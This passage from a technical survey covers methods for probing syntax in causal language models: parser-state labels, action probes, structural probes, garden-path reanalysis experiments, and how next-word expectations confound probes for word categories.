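One hundred human completions per prefix give the same standard error as 100 samples from a model, but collecting them for every word of a corpus would be far too expensive. People's completions in an experiment may also differ from the text on which a model was trained. Asking people to rate the possible readings takes fewer participants, but they may overlook the rarer reading, and their ratings must still be converted into probabilities. No study appears to have run all four methods on the same prefixes. A practical compromise would be to sample from a strong model that is not under study and collect human completions for a small subset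 of the prefixes as a check.

### Scoring a probe against a distribution

Let p̂ₖ be the estimated probability of label k and qₖ the probe's probability. The probe's excess loss is the KL term of its cross-entropy:

$$\sum_k \hat p_k \log_2 \frac{\hat p_k}{q_k}$$

If the estimated probability of the noun is 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.6 has an excess of 0.03 bits, and one that outputs 0.99 has an excess of 1.12 bits. Sampling error adds a little to every score. With 100 completions and two possible labels, even a probe that outputs the exact posterior would have an average excess of about 0.007 bits.

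The researcher can test calibration without any continuations. For example, they can collect the words to which the probe gives a noun probability of about 0.7 and check whether about 70% of them are nouns in the full parse. A probe that ignores its input can also pass, so the test is useful only alongside the excess loss.

An evaluation should report both scores separately for words whose label the prefix determines and for words whose label is still open. In the invented corpus from earlier, 5% of words were open, each with a noun probability of 0.7. A probe that outputs 0.99 for the noun at every open word has the same 98.5% accuracy as a probe that outputs the exact posterior. Its excess loss averages 0.056 bits over the whole corpus but 1.12 bits on the open words.

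A researcher could call a word's label open if more than 5% of the continuations give it a different label from the most common one. Parser errors alone can exceed this limit, as the 91% agreement for nouns and verbs suggests, so the limit should be higher than the parser's disagreement on unambiguous prefixes, which Aina and Linzen also tested. It is also safer to sort the words with one half of the continuations and score the probe with the other half. Otherwise, a chance excess of rare readings could both move a word into the open group and distort the distribution used to score the probe.

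## Parse states that cover only the words read so far

A researcher can choose labels that describe only the words read so far, instead of estimating the probability of each full-sentence label. A stack-based parser is a natural source of such labels, because after every word it holds a partial analysis of the sentence, called the parse state.

### How a stack-based parser works

A stack is a list that grows and shrinks only at one end, the top. Each item on the parser's stack is a word together with the dependents it has already received. The version that Eisape and colleagues use starts with the artificial root on the stack and has three actions:

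- Generate puts the next word on top of the stack.
- Left-arc makes the top word the head of the word just below it and takes that lower word off the stack.
- Right-arc makes the word just below the top the head of the top word and takes the top word off the stack.

Computational linguists call this set of actions arc-standard. The table shows how it parses "the dog bit the vet", leaving out the full stop. The top of the stack is on the right.

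| Word read | Stack just after reading it | Arcs before the next word | Stack before the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | ROOT, the | none | ROOT, the |
| dog | ROOT, the, dog | left-arc | ROOT, dog |
| bit | ROOT, dog, bit | left-arc | ROOT, bit |
| the | ROOT, bit, the | none | ROOT, bit, the |
| vet | ROOT, bit, the, vet | left-arc, right-arc, right-arc | ROOT |

A word that leaves the stack stays in the tree as a dependent of its head. Every word enters the stack once and leaves it once, so five words take ten actions. Action names vary between papers. The generate action is called "shift" in many parsers, and some authors swap "left" and "right".

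### When a word receives its head

In arc-standard, a word leaves the stack as soon as it gets its head, and after that it can't receive any dependents. So the parser can't attach a word to a head on its left until the word has all its own dependents. In "the dog bit the vet who treated it", the parser has read both "bit" and "vet" by the fifth word, but it links them only after the eighth.

Another set of actions, arc-eager, adds this arc at once. Its right-arc action attaches the incoming word to the word on top of the stack, then puts the incoming word on the stack, where it can still receive dependents. A fourth action, reduce, later removes a word that already has a head. Nivre's *Incrementality in Deterministic Dependency Parsing* compares the two sets on a three-word chain in which each word after the first depends on the one before it. Arc-standard must read all three words before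 it can add any arc, while arc-eager adds each arc when the dependent arrives.

Even arc-eager can't always connect the words read so far. In "bit the vet", "the" depends on "vet" and "vet" depends on "bit", so no arc in the tree directly joins "bit" and "the". When Nivre ran an arc-eager parser on Swedish text, the stack held at most one unconnected piece in 68.9% of parse states and at most three in 94.3%.

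### Labels from the parse state

A parse state supplies several values per word that a hypothesis function can return or a probe can predict. These are four of them for arc-standard, without counting the root:

| Label | the | dog | bit | the | vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack depth just after reading the word | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Next action | generate | left-arc | left-arc | generate | left-arc |
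| Category on top of the stack before the next word | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | root |
| Open dependents before the next word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Open dependents are words that still lack a head. In arc-standard, their number equals the stack depth. In arc-eager, the number can be lower because words with a head may stay on the stack.

The label depends on when the researcher records it. Just after the parser reads a word, that word is on top of the stack, so the top category is the word's own tag. After the parser adds arcs, the top can be an earlier word.

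Unlike head offsets, which can point to an unread word, the labels in the table never refer to one. Even "generate" as the next action means only that the parser needs another word.

### How later words still affect the labels

To produce such labels for a treebank, a program called the oracle uses the finished tree to choose the correct action at every step. (Nivre's *Deterministic Incremental Dependency Parsing* uses the term more broadly for any function that picks an action for each parse state, such as the classifier in a trained parser.) The usual arc-standard oracle chooses left-arc if the finished tree contains that arc. It chooses right-arc if the tree contains that arc and the top word already has all its dependents. Otherwise it chooses generate.

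Whether a word already has all its dependents can depend on words that the parser has not read. In the earlier example "My friends eat rice with fish", the stack after "rice" is ROOT, eat, rice. "Fish" will depend on "rice", so the oracle chooses generate. If the last word is "chopsticks", "rice" has no dependents to wait for, and the oracle attaches it to "eat" immediately. The stacks then differ:

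| Word just read | Stack, before "fish" | Stack, before "chopsticks" |
|---|---|---|
| rice | ROOT, eat, rice | ROOT, eat, rice |
| with | ROOT, eat, rice, with | ROOT, eat, with |

The oracle can't postpone the decision, because arc-standard can only link neighbours on the stack, and "rice" would end up between "eat" and "chopsticks" if it stayed there. The correct action at "rice" therefore depends on a word two positions later. At "with", the stack depth is 3 in one sentence and 2 in the other, although a causal model's hidden states are the same in both.

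Arc-eager avoids this particular leak. It attaches "rice" to "eat" in both sentences, keeps "rice" on the stack, and decides whether to remove it once the next word is "fish" or "chopsticks". But it must decide at "rice" whether the head is on the left. If the next word were "pudding", "rice" would depend on "pudding", and the correct action would be to put "rice" on the stack without an arc. Arc-standard doesn't have to make that decision at "rice", because it would choose generate before "pudding" just as it does before "with fish". Instead, it has to decide early whether a word is complete. Under SUD, arc-eager also has to guess the head of "with".

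Kitaev and colleagues call a representation speculative if one of its symbols encodes a decision before the prefix contains the evidence for it. In their example, "The Council approved the proposal on" can continue with "Monday" or "taxes". Transition-based parsers have to choose what "on" attaches to before they read the word that determines it.

*On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* describes arc-eager as strongly incremental and says some authors exclude arc-standard from this category because it may need input from arbitrarily far ahead. A strongly incremental parser must be able to build every possible partial tree from the prefix, but the prefix need not determine which of them is correct.

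### Three probes for parser actions

Eisape and colleagues trained probes to predict arc-standard actions from the hidden states of GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. They took the correct actions from the Penn Treebank, excluding trees with crossing arcs. A probe uses only the states at words already read to choose the actions before the next word. In the formulas, h₁ is the state at the top word of the stack and h₂ is the state at the word below it.

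The geometric probe assumes that a linear map B turns distances between states into distances in the tree, and the length of a state vector into the word's depth below the root:

$$P(\text{generate}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\delta_B(h_1,h_2)-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

$$P(\text{left-arc}) = \big(1-P(\text{generate})\big)\,\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert h_2\rVert_B-\lVert h_1\rVert_B}{\beta}\right)$$

$$P(\text{right-arc}) = \big(1-P(\text{generate})\big)\,\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert h_1\rVert_B-\lVert h_2\rVert_B}{\beta}\right)$$

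The sigmoid σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, τ is a threshold, and β controls how sharply the probabilities change. If the two words are far apart in the predicted tree, they probably share no arc, and the probe gives a high probability to generate. Otherwise, the deeper word is probably the dependent. The formulas here reverse the signs of the two depth differences printed in the paper, because the printed signs contradict the paper's own explanation.

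The stack classifier drops the geometric assumptions. It feeds the same two states into a small neural network, an MLP, and learns a vector e and a number b for each action a:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^{\top}\,\text{MLP}([h_1,h_2]) + b_a\right)$$

The stackless probe has no explicit stack. A recurrent network summarises the actions so far in a vector v, and attention uses v to select information from the states at all the words read:

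$$\tilde h = \text{Attention}(h_{<t}, v_j) \qquad\qquad P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^{\top}\,\text{MLP}([\tilde h, v_j]) + b_a\right)$$

For lack of computing resources, the researchers trained this probe only on the smaller GPT-2.

To turn action probabilities into trees, they used word-synchronous beam search. For each partial parse, the search looks for the 10 most probable series of actions that lead to the next word. It then pools the results, keeps the 10 best parses and moves on to that word. Comparing parses only at word boundaries is fairer than comparing them after each action, because some parses need more actions than others to reach the same word.

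The stack classifier found more correct heads than both the geometric probe and the stackless probe. Its advantage over the geometric probe is expected because it makes weaker assumptions. But the stackless probe had the best action perplexity, which is lower when the correct actions receive higher probabilities. Eisape and colleagues suggest that a stack may be the best current model of how these language models parse.

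The running example suggests a simpler explanation for the split result. After the parser has dealt with "bit", the stack is "ROOT, bit" and the correct action is generate. After it has attached "vet", the stack is "ROOT, bit" again, but the correct action is right-arc. The stack classifier receives the same two vectors both times, so it must divide its probability between the two actions. This worsens its perplexity but should do little harm to the tree, because no word remains to generate at the end. The stackless probe can use the action history and the state at "vet" to distinguish the two cases.

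Perplexity also includes information from later words, because it scores each action given the correct earlier actions, which the oracle chose from the finished tree. In "The dancer assigned the ballet", the oracle attaches "dancer" to "assigned" at once if "assigned" is the main verb, and leaves both on the stack if it is a participle. The actions up to "ballet" therefore depend on which reading is correct, even though "achieved" has not appeared. A probe given these actions can exceed the prefix ceiling. When the probe parses by itself, it continues from its own choices and does not get this information, so the number of correct heads is the better measure.

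Even that measure doesn't show that GPT-2 maintains a stack, because the parsing program keeps the stack and picks the two hidden states for the classifier. Those states only have to encode how their two words are related.

### What probabilities over action sequences repair

Part of the leak disappears if the target is a probability instead of one correct action, because the probability depends only on the prefix. As with full-sentence labels, training on the oracle's actions moves a sufficiently flexible probe toward their true proportions. Suppose 60% of sentences beginning "My friends eat rice with" keep "rice" on the stack. The correct description at "with" then assigns a weight of 0.6 to a parse state that contains "rice" and 0.4 to one that doesn't.

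The weights should change at the next word. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a parse state s is

$$P(s \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t+1}) \propto P(s \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)\; P(w_{t+1} \mid s, w_1,\ldots,w_t)$$

Suppose that "chopsticks" is the next word in 0.1% of the cases with "rice" on the stack and in 5% of the others. When "chopsticks" appears, the weight of the state with "rice" on the stack should fall from 0.6 to about 0.03.

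The search in Eisape and colleagues' study leaves out the last factor, because GPT-2's next-word probabilities don't depend on the probe's stack. The probabilities of the possible actions sum to 1 at each step, so the parses that extend the state with "rice" still have a combined weight of 0.6 after "chopsticks", minus any weight lost to forbidden actions or the limited beam.

The search can still return the right tree. "Rice" leaves the wrong parse with only poor actions. If the best of them has a probability of 0.5, that parse scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the correct parse continues with probability 0.95, it scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and wins. Good trees therefore don't prove that the weights are good estimates of what the prefix determines. Recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word from the stack, do include the missing factor.

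A beam of 10 also discards unlikely parse states. For some probes, an exact sum over all action sequences may be possible. *Dynamic Programming Algorithms for Transition-Based Dependency Parsers* (Kuhlmann, Gómez-Rodríguez and Satta, 2011) gives methods for arc-standard and arc-eager whose running time grows only polynomially with sentence length, even though the number of action sequences grows much faster. These methods require each action's score to depend on only a small part of the parse state. The stack classifier should qualify because it uses only two words, but the stackless probe depends on the whole history.

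Exact sums for a probabilistic grammar have become easier to compute with ordinary software. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) converts a grammar into a slightly larger one that generates exactly the prefixes of the original sentences, so any standard parser can compute a prefix's probability. Because the grammar also generates the words, each new word reweights the earlier analyses by Bayes' rule.

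### Interventions on ambiguous prefixes

Eisape and colleagues also tested whether the information their probes find affects GPT-2's predictions. They used prefixes such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause that continues with "went on".

In the first test, replacing "left" with "performed", which can't take "the party" as its object, made both GPT-2 models give "went on" a higher probability. The stack classifier's probabilities also moved toward the reading in which "the party" is a subject. In a further test, all three probes gave a parse a lower probability when the rest of the sentence fitted the other reading, and the effect was largest for the stack classifier.

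They then changed the hidden states directly, in many small steps of size ε, so that the probe gave a higher probability to a chosen parser action a:

$$\hat h = h + \epsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the probability rises fastest. The researchers made the change before the model produced the next word, then measured the probabilities of different continuations. With the stack classifier, pushing the states toward either reading made continuations that fit that reading more likely at several layers of both GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. Interventions with the geometric and stackless probes did not have the expected effect.

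The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smaller model, where Eisape and colleagues report that continuations such as "went on" became "∼8 fold (3 nats)" more likely. These two figures disagree, since 3 nats is a factor of e³, or about 20, while a factor of 8 is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats. The published conference version has the same error, so the true size of the effect is unclear.

The researchers call the effects small in absolute terms. They also included continuations that fit both readings or neither, and the changes there were harder to interpret, so moving the states along the probe's gradient may have altered more than the parse. The experiment still supports the modest causal claim that some of the information the stack classifier uses also influences the next word.

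### Action probes on a later model

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, by Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller, retrains the stack classifier on Pythia-70m. For prefixes like "After the politician signed the bill", the probe favoured an arc from "signed" to "bill". For prefixes like "The guitarist knew the song", it favoured the "generate" action, which Hanna and Mueller take to mean that the verb and noun are not linked. In every layer but the last, the probe gave both readings moderate probability, and Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model considers both.

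The probe results weakly support this conclusion. In most cases, the probe also gave some probability to the wrong reading in unambiguous versions of the sentences, so a non-zero value doesn't show that the model represents a reading as possible. Also, in arc-standard, generate does not mean that two words are unrelated. If "the bill" is the object of "signed" but continues with "that he had opposed", the correct action after "bill" is still generate, because "bill" is not yet complete. Some of the probability given to generate therefore belongs to the object reading. An arc-eager probe would separate the two readings better, because it would attach an object immediately. Eisape and colleagues mention arc-eager as a possibly better choice.

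Hanna and Mueller doubt that language models implement the mechanism the action probe assumes. Most of their evidence comes from sparse-autoencoder features. One feature in Pythia activates on words where a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause could end at "signed" or at "bill". A full-sentence label would mark only one of these, while a label based on the prefix would allow both.

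For prefixes like the one about the politician, the researchers also switched on such features for subjects, switched off those for objects and adjusted those for clause ends. This reversed Pythia's preferred reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held in a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type. In layers 3 and 4, between 35% and 45% of the features that mattered for the model's next word were also among the most important for the action probe. Random features would have almost no overlap, so the probe uses some of the same information as the model.

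They found similar features in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, but did not train an action probe on it. No one seems to have published action probes for a recent large model.

### Symbols learned from prefixes

Kitaev and colleagues avoid the oracle by letting training determine what to record at each word. Their system projects GPT-2's state at a word to a smaller vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest one in a fixed set, whose members serve as symbols. Training adjusts this step together with the network that builds the tree from the symbols, so that the symbols carry the information the network needs.

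The table gives F1 scores on development data for different numbers of symbols. The BERT symbols can depend on the whole sentence. The last column uses clusters of word vectors that ignore context.

| Symbols | GPT-2 | BERT | Words without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.71 | 38.42 | 27.92 |
| 8 | 86.28 | 87.41 | 65.88 |
| 32 | 93.50 | 94.82 | 79.51 |
| 256 | 94.49 | 95.41 | 85.86 |

With 256 symbols, reading only the prefix lowers the score by less than one point, and that drop also reflects other differences between GPT-2 and BERT. The drop is small because later symbols, such as the one at "Monday" or "taxes", can resolve earlier attachments.

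The symbols still record much of the structure early. In a system with 32 symbols, the subject and verb of "Luna smashed the pumpkin" received one pair of symbols in a main clause, another after "when" and a third in a relative clause. The researchers also ran the tree-building network after every word to find when each phrase took its final form. About half did so at the last word of their first part or at the next word. These partial trees are only a rough guide, because the network was trained only on complete sentences. After "on", it outputs a single tree with the phrase attached to the verb, even though both attachments are still possible.

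Each symbol depends only on the prefix, so later words can't affect it. But a symbol is hard to interpret as a label for probing, because its role in the tree can depend on the symbols after it. When the researchers rebuilt the trees from the symbols with a simple grammar, they reached an F1 of only about 76. Training also changed GPT-2's weights, so the symbols describe the adjusted model, not the original one. A symbol can leave a choice open, but it doesn't give the probability of each option.

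## What the model does when a later word settles the parse

In "Even though the band left the party went on", the word "went" shows that "the party" is the subject of a new clause, not the object of "left". A causal model's states at "left" and "party" are already fixed by then, so any record of the corrected analysis must be in the states at "went" and later words.

A bidirectional encoder can revise its states for earlier words if it is rerun on the longer text. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, reran RoBERTa after each added word and measured how far the state of a chosen token moved. In garden-path sentences, the pattern of movement changed around the word that forces the new reading. A classifier using only these movements could distinguish garden-path sentences from unambiguous versions almost perfectly.

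### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a method for recovering a whole dependency tree from hidden states. It uses the tree distance between two words, which is the number of arcs on the path that connects them. In "the dog bit the vet", the distance from "dog" to "bit" is 1, from "dog" to "vet" 2, and from the first "the" to "vet" 3. The probe is a linear map B, like the one in the geometric action probe. Training adjusts it so that the squared distance between two mapped states approximates the tree distance:

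$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j)$$

The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that the map is necessary because hidden states encode much besides syntax, so the distance between two complete states need not reflect the tree. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, but a second map that predicts each word's depth in the tree can provide one.

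Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for BERT and ELMo, whose states draw on words to the left and right. The method can also work for a causal model, because the researcher applies it after the model has read the whole sentence. The model computes the state at "dog" after reading both "the" and "dog", and the map only has to place that state at the right distance from the state at "the". The predicted distance between two words can therefore depend on all the text up to and including the later word.

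In the earlier example "My friends eat rice with fish", three arcs separate "eat" and "with", but only two do if the last word is "chopsticks". A probe on a causal model predicts the same distance in both sentences, because its prediction can't depend on any word after "with". Training penalises the absolute difference from the true distance, so the best single prediction is the median of the true distances across possible continuations. If 60% of continuations put the words three arcs apart and 40% put them two apart, the best prediction is 3.

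The tree can still be correct despite this error. "Eat" and "with" are not directly linked in either sentence, and the spanning tree only requires the correct links to be shorter than the alternatives. The state at "fish" can still be close to those at "rice" and "with", which produces the right links even though an earlier distance was a guess.

### GPT-2 and the state at "went"

Eisape and colleagues trained structural probes on GPT-2 before developing their action probes. For GPT-2 XL, the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances was 0.85, the same as for the much smaller BERT-base.

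Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, report the share of correct links that the probe recovers at each model's best layer. They used newspaper text from the Penn Treebank:

| Model | Reading direction | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | both | 78.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | left to right | 78.3% |
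| GPT-2 | left to right | 77.6% |
| ModernBERT-base | both | 76.2% |

The two causal models score within the range of the bidirectional ones. The probe recovered only 9.3% for a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the high scores do not come from the probe alone.

In the zero-delay parsing study, by contrast, the best left-to-right parser for English scored 17 points below the best bidirectional control. The two comparisons use different treebanks and methods, and the parsing scores also depend on the direction of each arc. But much of the contrast probably comes from timing, because the parser had to predict each word's label from the prefix, while the structural probe has the state at every word in the sentence.

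Eisape and colleagues also followed the recovered tree word by word through "Even though the band left the party went on". At "party", the tree linked that word to "left". At "went", the new word's state was between the two, closer to "party" than "left" was, and the spanning tree changed to the correct one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the squared distance between "left" and "party" is 1.2, and that the state at "went" is then 0.8 from "party" and 1.0 from "left". Connecting three words takes two links, so the spanning tree uses the two shortest and drops the link between "left" and "party". The distance between those two words is still 1.2, although they are now two links apart in the tree. A researcher who looked only at this pair would still conclude that "party" is the object of "left", and would see the correction only after recomputing the tree with "went" included.

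Eisape and colleagues point out two limitations of distance probes. A spanning tree connects every word, so it can't represent a word whose head hasn't appeared yet. The distances also don't give probabilities for competing parses. They developed their action probes to address both problems.

### The preference for nearby words

A simpler possible explanation for the correction at "went" is that the probe favours neighbouring words. "Party" and "went" are next to each other, while "the" separates "left" and "party", so such a probe would make the same change whether or not GPT-2 had revised its analysis.

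Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, show that structural probes favour nearby words. They tested two causal models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, as well as BERT-large. Besides ordinary text, they used 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on the link between them by about 0.4. The predictability of the words made little difference.

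In "The mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is next to the verb but isn't its subject. An extended version of the probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each arc, tended to link the verb to both nouns. Wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. The error was more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so either could agree with the verb. BERT-large had somewhat less difficulty with such sentences. But unread words can't be the main cause of the error, because a causal model has already read both nouns when it reaches "moves".

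Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most arcs in the probe's training data join neighbouring words, which may have biased the probe. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover, or may represent some structures poorly. Even so, the probes were far more accurate than a method based only on the distance between words in the sentence.

Vigneaux and colleagues analysed each type of arc separately. Three properties explained about three quarters of the differences in accuracy between types: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the heads are. That share was almost the same for BERT-base, GPT-2 and GPT-J, so the causal mask is unlikely to cause the effect of distance. Distance also doesn't always affect accuracy. In BERT-base, the probe recovered the link between "think" and "needs" in sentences like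 "I think he needs cookies" about equally well at short and long distances.

The GPT-2 example is therefore weak evidence that the state at "went" encodes a corrected parse. A stronger test would place another noun before the verb, as in "Even though the band left the party at the hotel went on". A probe that favoured adjacent words would link "went" to "hotel" instead of "party". Eisape and colleagues don't report such a test.

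### Where to read an arc

As a practical rule, a researcher should not read an arc from a causal model until the model has processed both words the arc connects. If later words could still change the arc, the researcher should wait for the word that rules this out.

Two sentences from Ding's study of garden paths show why the second part is necessary:

- While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.
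- While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods.

"Deer" is the subject of "ran" in the first sentence and the object of "hunted" in the second. A causal model's states at "hunted" and "deer" are the same in both, so a probe that compares these two states must be wrong about one of the sentences. The model's states can first differ at the next word, "ran" or "it".

When the words so far settle a noun's role, the model's state at the noun can be enough to identify that role. Ding trained a linear probe to tell subjects from objects using nouns in sentences without commas, then tested it on nouns that followed a comma. It was right 96% to 99% of the time in all seven models. For "deer" in the ambiguous sentences, such a probe shows only which role the model favours before it reads the next word.

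A researcher can read the corrected arc by recomputing the spanning tree at "ran" or by training a classifier on the states at "deer" and "ran" together. If this classifier fails, the result is hard to interpret because later words can attend directly to both positions, so the state at "ran" doesn't need to hold a complete copy of the new analysis.

### Competing readings and follow-up questions

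Before the deciding word, a model may represent more than one reading. Hanna and Mueller looked for this in Pythia-70m, using 24 prefixes like "After the politician signed the bill" and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song". In both types, the last noun could be the object of the verb before it or the subject of a new clause.

For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they estimated how much switching it off would change the model's preference between a continuation that fits the object reading and one that fits the subject reading. They kept and labelled the features with the largest effects, 65 for the first type of prefix and 155 for the second.

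In layers 3 to 5, the ambiguous prefixes activated features for both readings. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half of the features in each group were active. This supports the view that Pythia represents both readings before the deciding word, which Hanna and Mueller also concluded from their action probe. They caution that representing both readings does not imply that the model detects the ambiguity.

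People who realize they have misread a sentence can reread it. Timkey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which language-model surprisal could account for the difficulty of garden-path sentences when readers did not go back, but greatly underestimated how often the deciding word made them reread. A causal model has no equivalent of rereading during ordinary generation.

Hanna and Mueller tested whether a model reuses its earlier analysis when it answers questions about a finished sentence. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The correct answer is no. They distinguished repair from reanalysis. In repair, the model would rely on the subject and object features it had already computed. In reanalysis, it would ignore them and work from more basic features, such as the identity of each word, and might compute new syntactic features.

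Pythia scored 50%, no better than chance, so they used the larger Gemma-2-2b for this part. It answered 83.3% of questions correctly for sentences like the guitarist example and 70.9% for sentences like the politician example. The features that mattered for its answers barely overlapped with those that had mattered for predicting the next word (0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type). Changing the earlier subject and object features had little effect on the answers. Many of the features that mattered most for the answers made "Yes" or "No" more likely. One kind, for example, activates on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly".

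Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its earlier analysis nor builds a new syntactic one to answer the questions. The evidence is limited because the selected features explain only part of the model's behaviour. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a faithfulness score, which is 1 when the selected features alone reproduce the full model's preference between the two continuations. The scores were 0.07 and 0.23 for Gemma, and 0.20 and 3.48 for Pythia. A score of 3.48 means that the selected features produced a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's. Important features are therefore missing from the analysis, and the two tasks could share some of them. The experiment also tests how the model answers a question, which may differ from how it continues a text.

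### How an abandoned reading affects later text

Ding studied what happens when the text continues after a garden-path sentence. The experiments used 24 causal models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model read one sentence and then the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to make the next noun an object:

$$L = \log P(\text{washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{washed, the baby})$$

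A higher L means that the model is more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". The first sentence could affect L just because it lacks a comma or because of its verb, so Ding compared four versions:

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that can't | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

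Only the top left version leads the model to treat "the deer" as an object and then rules this out. For the versions without a comma, Ding subtracted the value of L after "slept" from the value after "hunted", and did the same for the versions with a comma. The residue is the first difference minus the second. It is the part of the effect that needs both a suitable verb and a missing comma.

The residue averaged 0.72 nats over 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds that a model makes the next noun an object. This is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object. The residue was positive in all 22 models, though close to zero in the smallest Pythia model. It was smaller on a separate set of 48 sentences, with a median of 0.36 nats.

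Part of the residue might come from the string "hunted the deer" rather than from a parse of the whole sentence. To check this, Ding used "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains the same string, but "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted". The median effect was 12% as large as the residue. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, it was 45%, so the string may matter more in that model.

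To find out which states cause the residue, Ding replaced states from the garden-path sentence with states from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is a subject from the start. One replacement covered "the deer" and the other covered the main clause, "ran into the woods". The table shows the share of the residue that remained in six of the nine models tested:

| Model | After replacing "the deer" | After replacing the main clause |
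|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |

In every model, replacing the states at "the deer" removed more of the residue than replacing the main clause did. When processing later text, the model therefore still uses states it computed under the object reading, even though the rest of the sentence has ruled that reading out. As a control, Ding replaced the states at "the deer" with states from another context in which the model also treated it as an object. This left 70% to 111% of the residue in the seven models tested, so replacing the states does not in itself remove the effect.

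The figures near 190% suggest that the main-clause states counteract the old reading in the two largest models. Ding supports this with a second measure, how surprising "cried" was in a later garden-path sentence, "While the nurse washed the baby cried". A high value means that the model favored reading "the baby" as an object. Replacing the states at "the deer" lowered the residue in all nine models, while replacing the main-clause states raised it in all nine. The states at "the deer" thus make another object more likely, and the main-clause states make a new clause more likely.

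The second effect also depends on how surprising the deciding word is. Ding kept each sentence the same up to "the deer" and varied only what came next. In three of the five models, a more surprising continuation reduced the later expectation of an object. The other two showed no clear effect, as Ding had predicted from earlier results.

These findings are compatible with those of Hanna and Mueller, because models may use different information to answer questions than to continue text. Ding's models often answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after the garden-path sentence. But the sentences that produced more of these wrong answers did not produce a larger residue. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, the correlation between wrong answers and residue ranged from −0.30 to 0.15.

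Some of Ding's predictions failed. The residue should grow with the strength of the initial object reading, so Ding added a context sentence before the garden path to make that reading more likely. The added sentence didn't strengthen the reading consistently enough to pass the study's check in any of the 11 models, so this test could not confirm the explanation. The replacement experiments are therefore the main causal evidence, and they cover only one type of English garden path.

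## Telling the current word's category from the next word's

Researchers looking for grammatical information in a causal model's state at "old" in "the old house stood" usually compare that state with the tag of "old". But the model also uses the state to predict "house", so some of the grammatical information in it concerns a word the model hasn't read. A researcher can easily mistake this for information about "old".

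### Why a state contains expectations

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its last-layer state by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) explains that training pulls the state toward the vector of the token that came next and away from those of other tokens. In the paper's experiments, a probe for the next token was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on hidden states than on aggregated attention values.

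Thousands of nouns could follow "the old". A unit that raises the scores of many nouns at once would be useful there, so training favours one that is active at "old". Being active at "house" would make the prediction worse, because the next word is probably not another noun. A unit that raises the scores of nouns is therefore active mostly on words that aren't nouns.

### One unit scored against two labels

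Suppose a unit is on whenever the model gives at least a 50% chance that the next word is a noun. In "the old house stood", it is on at "the" and "old" and off at "house" and "stood". The table gives invented counts for 1,000 words of similar text.

| Current tag | Example | Words | Unit on | Unit on and noun next | Unit off and noun next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the | 200 | 160 | 130 | 10 |
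| Adjective | old | 100 | 90 | 76 | 4 |
| Noun | house | 300 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Verb or other | stood | 400 | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| All | | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

The unit looks like a detector for determiners and adjectives to a researcher who scores it against the current tag. Of its 300 activations, 250 (83%) fall on these two categories, and it is on at 250 of the 300 determiners and adjectives (also 83%). Only 10 activations fall on nouns, so the researcher will not connect the unit with them.

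The researcher can also shift the tags by one position, so that each word gets the tag of the next word. Of the unit's 300 activations, 240 (80%) come right before a noun. There are also 300 nouns, so the unit is on before 80% of them. The shifted label scores lower than the wrong label, even though it is much closer to what the unit responds to.

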